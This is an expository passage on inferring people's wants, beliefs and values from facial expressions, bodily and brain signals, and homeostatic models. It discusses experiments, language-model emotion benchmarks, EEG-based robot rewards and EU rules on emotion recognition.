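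| What Grace wants | Where she thinks John is | Face while she waits | Face at the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| John dead | On the crashed plane | Pleased | Pleased |
| John dead | On a safe plane | Upset | Pleased |
| John alive | On a safe plane | Pleased | Upset |
| John alive | On the crashed plane | Upset | Upset |

Each row has a different pair of faces, so someone who sees both faces can work out what she wants and what she believes. Her expression when she gets the news shows what she wants, and a change of expression shows that she was wrong about where he was.

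If Grace smiled when displeased, every expression in the table would be reversed. An observer who didn't know this would get her wishes backwards but her belief right, because her expression would still change only when she had been wrong. In principle, an observer can identify a belief from two expressions without knowing which one means pleasure.

In practice, people infer wants more easily than beliefs. In each experiment, Wu and colleagues showed about 50 people a set of faces and asked how plausible each combination of want and belief was. The table counts the cases in which they rated the intended combination highest. The last column gives the correlation between their ratings and a Bayesian model's predictions.

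| Experiment | What participants saw | Want and belief both recovered | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plane crash, face at the news | 2 of 8 | 0.954 |
| 2a | Plane crash, faces before and after | 8 of 8 | 0.953 |
| 2b | The same, with simpler faces | 11 of 12 | 0.950 |
| 3 | Grace causes the outcome, face afterwards | 4 of 8 | 0.985 |
| 4 | Grace causes the outcome, faces before and after | 5 of 8 | 0.950 |

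In Experiment 1, participants consistently inferred what Grace wanted, but they correctly inferred her belief only when she got an outcome she had both wanted and expected. The researchers blended surprise into her face whenever her belief was false. Other participants could see the surprise when shown the faces without the story, yet it hardly affected what people inferred about her beliefs. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the surprise as a sign of stronger pleasure or distress. In Experiment 2a, also showing her face while she waited enabled participants to infer her beliefs correctly.

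Experiment 2b replaced the blended faces with simple ones, some of which showed only surprise. Participants failed in only one case, where Grace wanted John dead, thought he was safe and looked surprised that he had died. Perhaps people expect anybody to look surprised at a death, though participants succeeded in the matching case where she wanted him alive.

In Experiments 3 and 4, Grace puts an unlabelled white powder in John's coffee. She thinks it is either poison or sugar, and John then lives or dies. When her action made sense given her want and belief, participants could correctly infer both from a single facial expression. When it didn't, as when she wanted John dead but thought the powder was sugar, they mostly inferred the want correctly but chose a belief that made the action sensible. Seeing her face beforehand helped in only one of the four cases of this kind.

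The Bayesian model shows why. Write W for what Grace wants, B for what she believes, A for her action, O for the outcome, and F₀ and F₁ for her faces before and after it. Then

P(W, B | A, O, F₀, F₁) ∝ P(F₁ | W, B, A, O) × P(F₀ | W, B, A) × P(A | W, B) × P(W, B)

The first two factors on the right are the signal model, the third is the planner and the last is what the observer thought to begin with. Suppose we know that Grace wanted John dead, and he dies. She looks pleased and surprised, a face we expect with probability 0.6 if she believed the powder was sugar and 0.4 if she believed it was poison. She would put the powder in his coffee with probability 0.9 if she thought it was poison and 0.1 if she thought it was sugar. If the two beliefs were equally likely to begin with, the odds that she thought it was poison are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or six to one. If she had also looked upset beforehand,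 and that face were four times as likely under the belief in sugar, the odds would fall only to three to two. These numbers are invented, but participants made the same mistake in this case, with or without the earlier face.

Wu and colleagues asked separate groups of people to rate each factor, then used the ratings to predict the test group's judgements. Without the faces, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.53. Without the action, they fell to 0.84 in Experiment 3 and 0.89 in Experiment 4, although the drop in Experiment 4 was not statistically significant. The high correlations show that people reason consistently about Grace, whether they predict her actions and expressions from her wants and beliefs or infer her wants and beliefs from her actions and expressions, but they cannot show that real people in her position would make those faces.

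People discount a facial expression when it conflicts with the assumption that the person acted sensibly, which is worrying for anyone trying to learn values. Wu and colleagues mention coercion, addiction and compulsion as cases where this could mislead us. Choices are also poor evidence of values in these cases, so an observer would particularly want to take the expression into account.

The method would also do little to explain why the woman at risk of Huntington disease is waiting. Under all three explanations, she would prefer a good result to a bad one, so she would look pleased if the result was good and upset if it was bad. An observer would have to tell the explanations apart by the strength of her expression, which is as ambiguous as her racing heart. She would also have to take the test she is avoiding.

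### How children learn to do it

Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, gave a similar task to 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed the same before and after the outcome, the children worked out what she wanted but not consistently what she believed. When the expression changed from positive to negative or the reverse, only the older children worked out both. Adults worked out both every time.

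In *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, children with an average age of 5.9 years did better, using both change and stability. They did not treat surprise as a sign of a false belief. They tended to think a character had been right if the character looked happy about an outcome and wrong if the character looked unhappy, which is unreliable when the character expects a bad outcome.

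These results do not rule out the simpler view, described in *Calculated Feelings*, that young children memorise scripts, such as which events usually make people sad, without understanding why. Wu and colleagues tested an alternative of this general kind for adults, using a statistical model that linked features of the events and faces directly to mental states. Its median correlation with judgements it had not been fitted to was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model.

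### Predicting feelings in a game of trust

Most people's wants are more mixed than Grace's. In the British game show *Golden Balls*, two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) modelled how observers predict the players' feelings when the choices are revealed.

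Their model first infers what a player wants from the player's choice. It assumes that players care, to different degrees, about money, about not taking more than the other player and about not ending up with less. It also assumes that they care about what the audience will conclude about each of these motives, and that their choices are softmax. If we ignore reputation and the model's adjustments to large sums, a player does better by splitting when

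q(a − m/2) > (1 − q)k

where q is the probability that the other player splits, m is the weight on money, a the dislike of coming out ahead and k the dislike of being left behind. With m = 0.6 and a = 0.8, a player who hates being left behind (k = 0.5) should split only if the other is more likely than not to split. One who hardly minds (k = 0.1) should do so if the chance is above one in six. Seeing that a player split therefore tells us about a mixture of trust and motives, much as with Manski's proposers in the ultimatum game.

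The players' feelings could help separate these. If the other player steals, the first player should feel much more envy than the second. The model calculates such reactions from four kinds of appraisal: how much the player values the outcome, how far it differs from what they expected, how things would have gone if they had chosen differently, and how things would have gone if the opponent had. Houlihan and colleagues then fitted a formula linking these appraisals to 20 emotions, using predictions from 554 people.

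They tested the model on predictions by another 1,512 people about 20 invented players, each with a photograph and a short description. The model's agreement with these predictions was 0.854, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement fell to 0.762 when the model left out what a player's choice revealed about their motives, and to 0.663 when it included only a concern for money. This simplest version did not reproduce, for example, observers' expectation that a player who shares the pot will feel about as much joy as one who steals all of it.

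The model was worse at telling individual players apart. For example, observers predicted that a software engineer who split would feel more envy than a city councillor who did the same, because they thought the engineer would mind being cheated more. The model's agreement with observers on such differences was 0.439, compared with about 0.1 for the two simpler versions. Agreement was limited partly because observers disagreed with each other about many of the players.

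Houlihan and colleagues did not try to infer motives from emotions, although they suggest combining their model with models of facial expression. They also state that they tested whether the model resembles observers, not whether either is right about the players. Accuracy could not be tested because the players were invented.

### Agreement with observers and accuracy about the person

Many tests of language models are also limited because they measure agreement with the majority of people, who can be wrong about what someone wants. Gandhi and colleagues gave 1,280 questions about fictional characters to 567 participants and three models from 2024 or earlier. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it chose the majority's answer about what a character had wanted 89 percent of the time, while participants agreed with the majority 86 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the model shares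 people's assumptions about emotions.

Scoring answers against a theory is no more reliable. Yeo and Jaidka gave four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, stories about betrayal and cooperation and asked which of six emotions a character would feel. The models' answers matched appraisal theory 52 to 58 percent of the time. When inferring an outcome from an emotion, the models linked both anger and disappointment to betrayal, although the theory ties anger more closely to unfairness. However, the theory may be a poor standard. In some of Gandhi and colleagues' stories, people's choices of emotion matched theoretical predictions only 41 percent of the time, but people agreed with one another 69 percent of the time.

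To find out whether an observer is right, we need evidence from the person observed. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 people to describe a recent event in their lives and report how they had felt and why. For half of the stories, five strangers then tried to work out the answers from the text. The table compares the average stranger with two language models. The emotion scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed emotions and wrongly added ones.

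| Compared with the person's own report | Human stranger | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in rating appraisals (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Naming negative emotions (higher is better) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Naming positive emotions (higher is better) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |

The models were better than strangers at most of these judgements, but neither was very accurate. Stronger models have appeared since. The models had the most trouble judging people's certainty about the outcome, their sense of control and whom they held responsible. They were better at judging how much the event mattered. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who infer wants more easily than beliefs.

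Every model predicted a person's appraisals better when Sun and colleagues gave it that person's own explanation of how they had seen the event. Most models did worse with explanations they had generated themselves than with the story alone. The story evidently left out information that only the person could supply.

Observers can also agree closely and still be wrong. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), language models labelled the emotions in people's posts more consistently with one another than human annotators did. But agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 for both humans and models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If several models learned the same mistaken assumption, asking more of them would only make us more confident in it.

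People often disagree about which emotions a face shows. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions, and the experts agreed little on most of them. The study found that models can score below or above the experts' level of agreement, depending on how researchers extract the models' ratings. The portraits are computer-generated, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could recognise what a real person felt.

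Self-reports are a better standard, but people can misremember or misdescribe their feelings. A machine that is right about someone's feelings may also still be wrong about what they want. *AttuneBench* (2026) ranked 11 language models on several skills in emotional conversations, including following a person's feelings and predicting their preferences, and found that the rankings for different skills were largely independent of each other. Skill at recognising emotions is therefore a poor reason to choose a model for learning values.

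### Whether faces are reliable enough

Researchers chose the faces discussed so far because they looked happy, sad or surprised. In *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that in real life, people express the same emotion in different ways and make similar faces when they feel different things. Ogren, writing for the Society for Affective Science, notes that people sometimes interpret smiles as condescension.

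*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were even moderately reliable (people usually make them when they feel the emotion) and specific (people seldom make them otherwise). Because the actors were performing, this is evidence about how people portray emotions and only indirectly about how they show real ones.

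An unreliable sign can still carry some information. If people smile 30 percent of the time when they get what they want and 20 percent when they don't, a smile raises the chance that someone got what they wanted from 50 to 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the man with the boxes. Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if the observer knows that those rates apply to this person in this situation.

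Culture makes it harder to know what an expression means. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania see the supposedly universal emotions in faces, and concludes that people learn these meanings from their culture. By contrast, *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* describes a study in 27 countries that found significant agreement on six expressions. Wu and colleagues expect culture to affect which reactions are likely, but think the ability to reason from reactions to wants and beliefs is probably universal. If so, an observer would still need a different signal model for each culture.

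Those who favour context-based models can accept much of this, because they do not claim that a face has a fixed meaning. Wu and colleagues assume only that people who share a culture can learn something from a face in a well-described situation, and Houlihan and colleagues predict emotions without using the face at all. Appraisal theory may explain some of the variation. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes the view that separate appraisals produce separate parts of an expression. If so, two angry people who interpreted the event differently should look different.

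Context also improves machines' predictions. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) gave a small vision-language model both a face and its context. Telling the model to rely more on the face when it was more expressive raised the correlation for valence from 0.58 to 0.68. But when Gandhi and colleagues added faces to one set of stories, Claude 3.5's agreement with people about what had happened fell from 87 to 73 percent. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* found that people also have trouble combining the two, with differences between individuals and between kinds of emotion.

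Timing is another difficulty. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that these models confuse rare emotions with common ones and are insensitive to the order of video frames. Insensitivity to order would mainly hinder inferences about wants. An observer can tell from any change in Grace's expression that she was wrong about where John was, but needs the order of the two expressions to tell whether she wanted him alive or dead.

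Observers who rely heavily on context will learn least about people whose values are unusual, a drawback that these comparisons don't measure. We often know what a face means in context because we have already assumed what the person wants. Wu and colleagues wrote their stories so that participants would take seriously the idea that Grace wanted John dead. In ordinary life, we might put the chance of this at one in a thousand. If a smile at the news were four times as likely from someone who wanted him dead as from someone who didn't, it would raise that chance only to about one in 250. We would sensibly look for another explanation, such as shock, and would fail to notice if she really did want him dead.

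People also control their faces. Psychologists who believe each emotion has a typical expression attribute many exceptions to *display rules*, the social conventions about which feelings to show. *When You're Smiling* lists these rules along with suppressed feelings and cultural effects. The explanation is plausible, since most of us have smiled at an unwelcome present. But without independent evidence of when a rule applies, it can reconcile almost any face with almost any feeling. According to *Language and Hidden Emotion Understanding in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children*, children begin to grasp between the ages of four and six that the feelings people show can differ from the ones they have, so an observer of anyone much older has to allow for disguise.

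A player who has just stolen the pot on television has good reason to look sorry, even if she isn't. An observer could try to account for this by estimating how much she cares about her reputation, as Houlihan and colleagues do for the choice to split or steal. But an expression she puts on for the audience is another action chosen for its effects, so to interpret it the observer would again need to know her beliefs, her aims and how well she pursues them.

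## Learning from bodily and brain measurements

Pulse and brain responses are harder to fake than facial expressions. Robotics researchers have used such signals to train machines, mainly to spare people from rating every action and to include those who cannot speak or press a button. They record a signal while someone watches or controls a machine, then run the recording through a *decoder*, a program that turns each stretch of it into a score. The machine adds the score to its reward or uses it as extra evidence about which of its actions were good.

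A decoder is a signal model that researchers fit to examples with labels such as "the robot made a mistake here". Whoever supplies the labels decides what the decoder's score means.

### Robots that learn from error signals

The *error-related potential* is a brief, involuntary change in voltage on the scalp when someone notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. Researchers record it with electrodes on the head, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy explain in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (2026) that in a simple choice task, the voltage dips about 80 milliseconds after the mistake, and a larger rise follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds.

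In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used the response as a reward for a robot learning what people's gestures meant. In a simulated version with seven people, the decoder reached 91 percent accuracy, averaged over mistakes and correct actions, and the robot learned the gestures.

Two studies from 2025 tried harder tasks. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. With a *sparse* reward, which came only from finishing the task or hitting something, the arm's success rate was still zero late in training. Adding the decoded EEG signal raised it to 39 percent. With a *dense* reward, designed by hand to favour movements close to an ideal path, the rate was 54 percent. The decoder was right 70 to 90 percent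 of the time for most of the 12 people whose recordings the team used. Of the three weights they tried for the neural signal (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), the largest worked best.

In a follow-up with a seven-jointed arm, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, calculated the reward at each step as

r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

where r_env is the sparse reward, p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person saw a mistake, and α is the weight on the neural signal.

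| Weight α | Success rate | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A weight of 0.5 did more harm than good, apparently because it made the arm too cautious. Results also varied so much between runs that the best weight is uncertain.

The formula shows why a mediocre decoder can still help. Suppose the decoder outputs only "mistake" or "no mistake", and is right with probability *a* whether the movement was good or bad. A good movement then gains α(a − 0.5) on average and a bad one loses the same amount. With α = 0.3, that is 0.09 at 80 percent accuracy and 0.03 at 60 percent. As long as *a* is above 0.5, decoding errors shrink the average difference between good and bad movements but do not reverse it, so a robot can still learn from it over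 the many thousands of movements it makes in training.

However, nobody watched either arm. Both studies replayed EEG from an earlier experiment in which 12 people had watched a different robot, and neither explains how it matched the recorded reactions to the simulated arm's mistakes. Without such matching, the EEG would contain no information about what the arm was doing. Kim, Shin and Lee suggest that their arm took less direct routes than the one with the dense reward because it was following people's preference for avoiding obstacles. But the 12 people never saw those routes, so they cannot have reacted to them.

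*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using recordings of 21 people who had watched or steered the same simulated robot that produced the training data. The researchers measured blood flow at the front of the brain with near-infrared light (fNIRS). Adding the decoded score to the reward made little or no difference, but adding it to the robot's estimates of the long-run value of its actions sped up learning. This gain shrank when the researchers added noise to the decoder, so the brain signal was probably responsible for it.

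### Earlier work with faces and pulses

The idea of learning from unintended reactions is older than these studies. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, measured the pulse in the fingers of four people as they drove through a simulated maze. When people are afraid, the body diverts blood away from the fingers and the pulse there weakens, sometimes before a collision happens. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view, then gave a simulated car the reward

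r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

where r is the reward for the driving task, r̃ is the predicted pulse strength and λ sets the balance between them. With a suitable balance, the car learned faster than it did with either reward alone. The task reward told the car where to go, and the pulse warned it about walls.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict a simulated taxi's points from the facial expressions and head movements of people watching it. The taxi earned 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched, and their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers could assume that they wanted it to do well. The trained network could rank the three kinds of event better than chance. The task was hard for humans too. When six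 of the researchers tried to work out the ranking from the recordings, only one did clearly better than guessing.

Because the network's only input was the person's reactions, Cui and colleagues could also apply it to a different task, in which a robot sorted cans for recycling. The network's ranking of the robot's performances, pooled over all the viewers, had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking. This is relevant to learning values because it lets us fit a signal model where we know what people want and use it where we don't. The method works only if people react the same way in both settings, and in this test they were again watching for money.

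### Speeding up a task and finding out what someone wants

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as success before they recorded anyone. They labelled the recordings on the basis that the can belonged at the goal and the taxi should avoid parked cars. If a viewer had privately hoped that the robot would drop the can, the labels would have been the same. The experiments therefore show that a signal from the body or brain can help a machine learn a task faster, but not that the signal can reveal what the task should be.

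Santaniello and colleagues label the robot's actions by comparing them with those of a near-optimal policy, and they acknowledge that a participant may have judged the actions differently.

Error-related potentials also depend on what a person expects. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the robot made mistakes in 20 to 35 percent of trials, so mistakes were both less common and worse than correct actions. A decoder trained on such data may partly be detecting surprise. Researchers could check this by varying how often the robot makes mistakes, much as Caplin and Dean varied the odds of winning to tell surprise from reward.

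*Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021) comes closer than the rest of this work to learning a preference. In its experiment, a real robot arm moved past obstacles such as a wine glass, and the 13 participants could differ in how close they would let it pass. While the researchers were fitting the decoder, each participant held a joystick and released it whenever a movement seemed too risky, so the labels came from that person's own judgement.

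The decoder then gave each new movement a weight of 1 − p, where p was the probability of an error response. An IRL method used the weighted movements to infer a reward function for the space around the obstacle. In the first experiment, eight people corrected 60 of 224 movements (27 percent) before the arm had learned anything and 9 of 336 (3 percent) afterwards. The arm also learned to pass closer to the glass for some people than for others. The early movements were random, so a policy of simply keeping the arm far from the glass might have produced part of the improvement.

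This experiment identified something people wanted, but only because the researchers had already narrowed the question to how the arm should pass an obstacle. Even then, wants and beliefs were hard to separate. A participant might object to a movement because they dislike near misses, or because the arm seems, from their seat, to be heading straight for the glass. In the second experiment, how often people corrected the arm seemed to depend on the angle from which they saw it move, although the differences between movements were not statistically significant.

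### One racing heart, several causes

A bodily signal can be measured accurately without revealing its cause. Sennesh and Ramstead give the example of a raised heartbeat, which could mean attraction or exercise, and cite a 1981 experiment by Gregory White and colleagues. Men ran on the spot for either fifteen seconds or two minutes and then watched a video of a woman. The longer run made them like an attractive woman more and an unattractive woman less. Because the same bodily state strengthened both reactions, an observer could not have told from a man's pulse which one he was having.

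In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected volunteers with adrenaline and warned only some of them that it would make their hearts race. Each volunteer then waited with an actor who behaved either euphorically or angrily. Volunteers who could not explain their symptoms tended to share the actor's mood more than those who could, but they did not differ reliably from volunteers who had received a placebo. In 1979, Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo failed to reproduce the euphoria, and Christina Maslach found that unexplained arousal mostly made people feel bad, whatever the actor did. Rainer Reisenzein concluded in a 1983 review that arousal from an unrelated source can intensify an emotion, but found little support for the stronger claims of Schachter's theory.

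Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron's 1974 study has a similar record. A woman interviewed men on either a high, swaying bridge or a low, solid one, and offered them her telephone number. Of those who took it, 9 of 18 from the high bridge later called her, compared with 2 of 16 from the low one. The men had chosen which bridge to cross, so the two groups may already have differed. In 1979, Douglas Kenrick and colleagues reported four failures to replicate the effect of fear on attraction. A 1998 meta-analysis by Craig Foster and colleagues found that arousal does affect attraction, even when people can easily tell what aroused them. Misattribution does not explain the effect in those cases.

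These experiments are weak evidence that people often mistake one emotion for another. They better support a more modest claim, that the strength of a reaction to one thing can come partly from something else. That is enough to mislead a machine that measures how much someone cares by how strongly they react.

Studies have not shown that each emotion has its own bodily pattern, which a machine with enough sensors could use to distinguish fear from joy. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the idea that such patterns exist the "fingerprints hypothesis". Erika Siegel and colleagues tested it in 2018 with a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat, sweating and other automatic functions. Emotions changed many of the measurements, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish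 one emotion from another, and responses varied considerably within each emotion. A 2022 meta-analysis by Maciej Behnke and colleagues found that 11 positive emotions produced weak and highly variable changes, or none. A machine that relied on such measurements might therefore learn more about what people fear than about what they enjoy.

Some studies report more structure. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, people watched film clips chosen to evoke five emotions, and certain bodily states occurred more often during some clips than others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself may have contributed. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes a more general problem. Researchers usually start with categories such as anger and fear, pick films or music they expect to evoke typical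 examples, and train a program to tell the categories apart. The program's success may depend on that selection, and it may do worse on less typical feelings in ordinary life.

A machine that is learning values mostly needs to detect whether a feeling is good or bad (its valence), so it may not need to name the emotion. Bodily signals are somewhat more helpful for detecting valence than for naming emotions. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, heart rate, the startle reflex and facial muscle activity are related to valence, while sweating and pupil size are related more to arousal. Detecting that someone feels bad would still not reveal what they feel bad about.

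### What context and calibration recover

Context can make the same reading informative or nearly useless. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a man is attracted to the person he is talking to. If he is sitting quietly, the probability that his heart races might be 0.6 if he is attracted and 0.1 if he isn't, so a racing heart raises our estimate to 60 percent. If he has just run up the stairs, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.9, and a racing heart raises it only to 21 percent. Knowing about the stairs keeps us from drawing the wrong conclusion, but we still don't know whether he is attracted. To get better evidence, we would have to measure his heart rate again after he had rested.

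Calibration deals with differences between people's signals. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded brain blood flow in 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot and two video games. They trained decoders to tell good performance from bad, or to distinguish three levels of performance. The scores below are averages on a scale where 1 is perfect.

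| What the decoder learned from | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| A group that included the person | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Other people only | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Other people, plus about a fifth of this person's data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A decoder trained only on other people's data did no better than guessing on a new person. Adding a little of that person's data raised it above chance, but it still did much worse than a decoder trained on that person alone.

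Calibration can be slow. Batzianoulis and colleagues' robotic arm needed only three to five movements to learn a person's preference, but only after the researchers had recorded 400 movements per person to fit its decoder. Calibration also needs labels, so someone has to decide what the person wanted or felt in each example. For the woman at risk of Huntington disease, records of her pulse during ordinary telephone calls would show whether a call from the clinic alarms her more than usual, but they would not distinguish dread from pessimism.

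### Limits outside the laboratory

Achanccaray and colleagues found only 13 studies that used error-related potentials to improve collaboration between people and robots, all of them in laboratories. Average accuracy ranged from 54 to 87 percent. Mental effort and boredom weakened the signal, so detection may fail when someone is busy or has been supervising a reliable machine for hours. Responses are also harder to detect when their timing is unknown. In Batzianoulis and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 83 percent when the decoder was given the time at which the person released the joystick, and 70 percent when it monitored the signal continuously.

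People may also change their reactions once they know a machine is learning from them. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could do this to manipulate a robot, perhaps at the expense of others, for example when it has to find its way through a crowded hospital. Bodily signals seem harder to manage than faces, which would also make them harder to keep private. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* combined studies in which people tried to reduce their negative feelings. The effects on automatic responses such as heart rate and sweating were small and inconsistent, while those on a muscle used in frowning and on the startle reflex were larger and more reliable.

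For now, people would notice the electrodes needed to record their EEG, but McDuff and Kapoor point out that cameras can measure a pulse without contact. Cui and colleagues worry that companies or campaigns could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, and use them to infer sensitive beliefs or make the messages more persuasive.

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the resulting duties until December 2027. Organisations that use emotion recognition systems must generally tell people when they are exposed to them.

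The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include physiological characteristics. A system that infers stress from a worker's pulse would probably fall under the ban. An error-related potential is a harder case, since noticing that a robot has dropped something is not obviously an emotion or an intention. The question could matter in factories, where one study that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed proposes using the signal to stop a robot in an emergency. The developers of such a system could appeal to the safety exception, which would not cover a company that used the same headset to find out how workers felt about their jobs.

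## Models of the body and emotion as an inductive bias

The decoders used to train robots learned to interpret brain signals or a pulse from examples that researchers had labelled as good or bad. A theory of where feelings come from could replace some of those labels. For example, if we knew that a drink is rewarding to the extent that it relieves a shortage of water, we could estimate how much someone would value it from how thirsty they were, before we saw them choose.

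A model of the body would add information that behaviour alone does not provide. The eye has receptors for light, but no sense organ has receptors for reward. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) explains that researchers therefore define rewards by what people and animals do to get them. Under that definition, "animals seek reward" means little more than "animals seek what they seek". By contrast, we can measure the water in someone's body without watching their choices.

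A theory narrows the possibilities only if it specifies which internal variables matter, how they determine reward and how they change when the person acts. Suppose thirst and hunger each have ten levels, and a person can eat or drink. A learner with no theory has to find 200 rewards, one for each act at each combination of levels. If a single formula covers them all, the learner only has to find its few parameters.

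### Reward as the relief of a need

The clearest formula of this kind comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis is the body's tendency to keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to a target, the *set point*. Following the psychologist Clark Hull, who developed the idea in the 1940s, they call the distance from the set point the *drive*:

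D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the level of one variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that shape the curve. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared shortages. A hiker who is short of 2 units of water and not hungry has a drive of 4. Drinking one unit brings a reward of 3, and drinking two brings 4. A third unit takes him past the set point, so drinking three brings only 3, and drinking five brings −5. Because the reward falls once he has drunk enough, the formula avoids Sennesh and Ramstead's criticism of models of the brain that equate reward with an amount of juice or food. They object that no organism tries to take in as much as it can.

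A model of the body can also explain behaviour that would otherwise seem to need a separate preference. Suppose the value of a drink to a hiker is how much it reduces the square of his water deficit. If he is short of 4 units, a guaranteed drink of 2 units is worth 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth 8 on average. He takes the guaranteed drink, and an observer who ignored his body might conclude that he dislikes risk for its own sake.

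The values of n and m affect behaviour in ways an observer can test. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) notes that if both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance. A hiker short of 3 units of water and 4 of food then has a drive of 5. Drinking 3 units lowers it to 4, for a reward of 1, but the same drink would give a reward of 3 if he were not hungry. If the drive were the squared distance instead, hunger would not change the value of water. Keramati and Gutkin prefer values of n and m for which one need reduces the reward for satisfying another, because animals behave this way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

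They also prove that anyone who discounts the future and collects as much of this reward as possible will stay as close to the set point as possible. If the drive starts at D₀, passes through D₁, D₂ and so on, and ends at zero, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Since D₀ is fixed, maximising the total means minimising the later drives. Without discounting (γ = 1), the second term vanishes and the route no longer affects the total. A person could then put off drinking for any length of time, as long as they drank in the end.

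For an observer trying to learn values, the proof also exposes an ambiguity. We can rewrite the reward for moving from state H to state H′ as

D(H) − D(H′) = −(1 − γ)D(H′) + [γΦ(H′) − Φ(H)], where Φ = −D

The part in square brackets is potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. We therefore cannot tell from the hiker's choices whether he enjoys the relief of drinking or dislikes every hour of thirst. Either description would lead to the same advice about when to drink, but they differ when we compare how well two people's days went. If we counted relief, someone who starts the day with a drive of 16 and immediately drinks their fill would collect a reward of 16 and someone who is never thirsty would collect nothing, so we would have to say that the thirsty person had the better day.

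### Choices at two levels of thirst

Now suppose the hiker is short of 4 units of water and 3 units of food, and has to choose between a bottle of water and a sandwich, each of which reduces the matching shortage by 2 units. With the squared version of the drive, the bottle is worth 16 − 4 = 12 and the sandwich is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so he takes the bottle.

He might instead take the water because he always likes it more than sandwiches, whether or not he is thirsty, or need and liking might each account for half of its value.

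| Explanation | Bottle when short of 4 units | Bottle when short of 2 units | Sandwich | Choice when short of 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 12 | 4 | 8 | Sandwich |
| Fixed liking | 12 | 12 | 8 | Bottle |
| Half need, half liking | 12 | 8 | 8 | Either |

If we only saw him when he was 4 units short, we could not tell these explanations apart, even if his choices had softmax noise, because in all three the bottle is worth 4 more than the sandwich. A single change in his thirst is enough to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues showed that an observer can learn more by seeing the same values at work in two situations, and changes in the body create a new situation several times a day.

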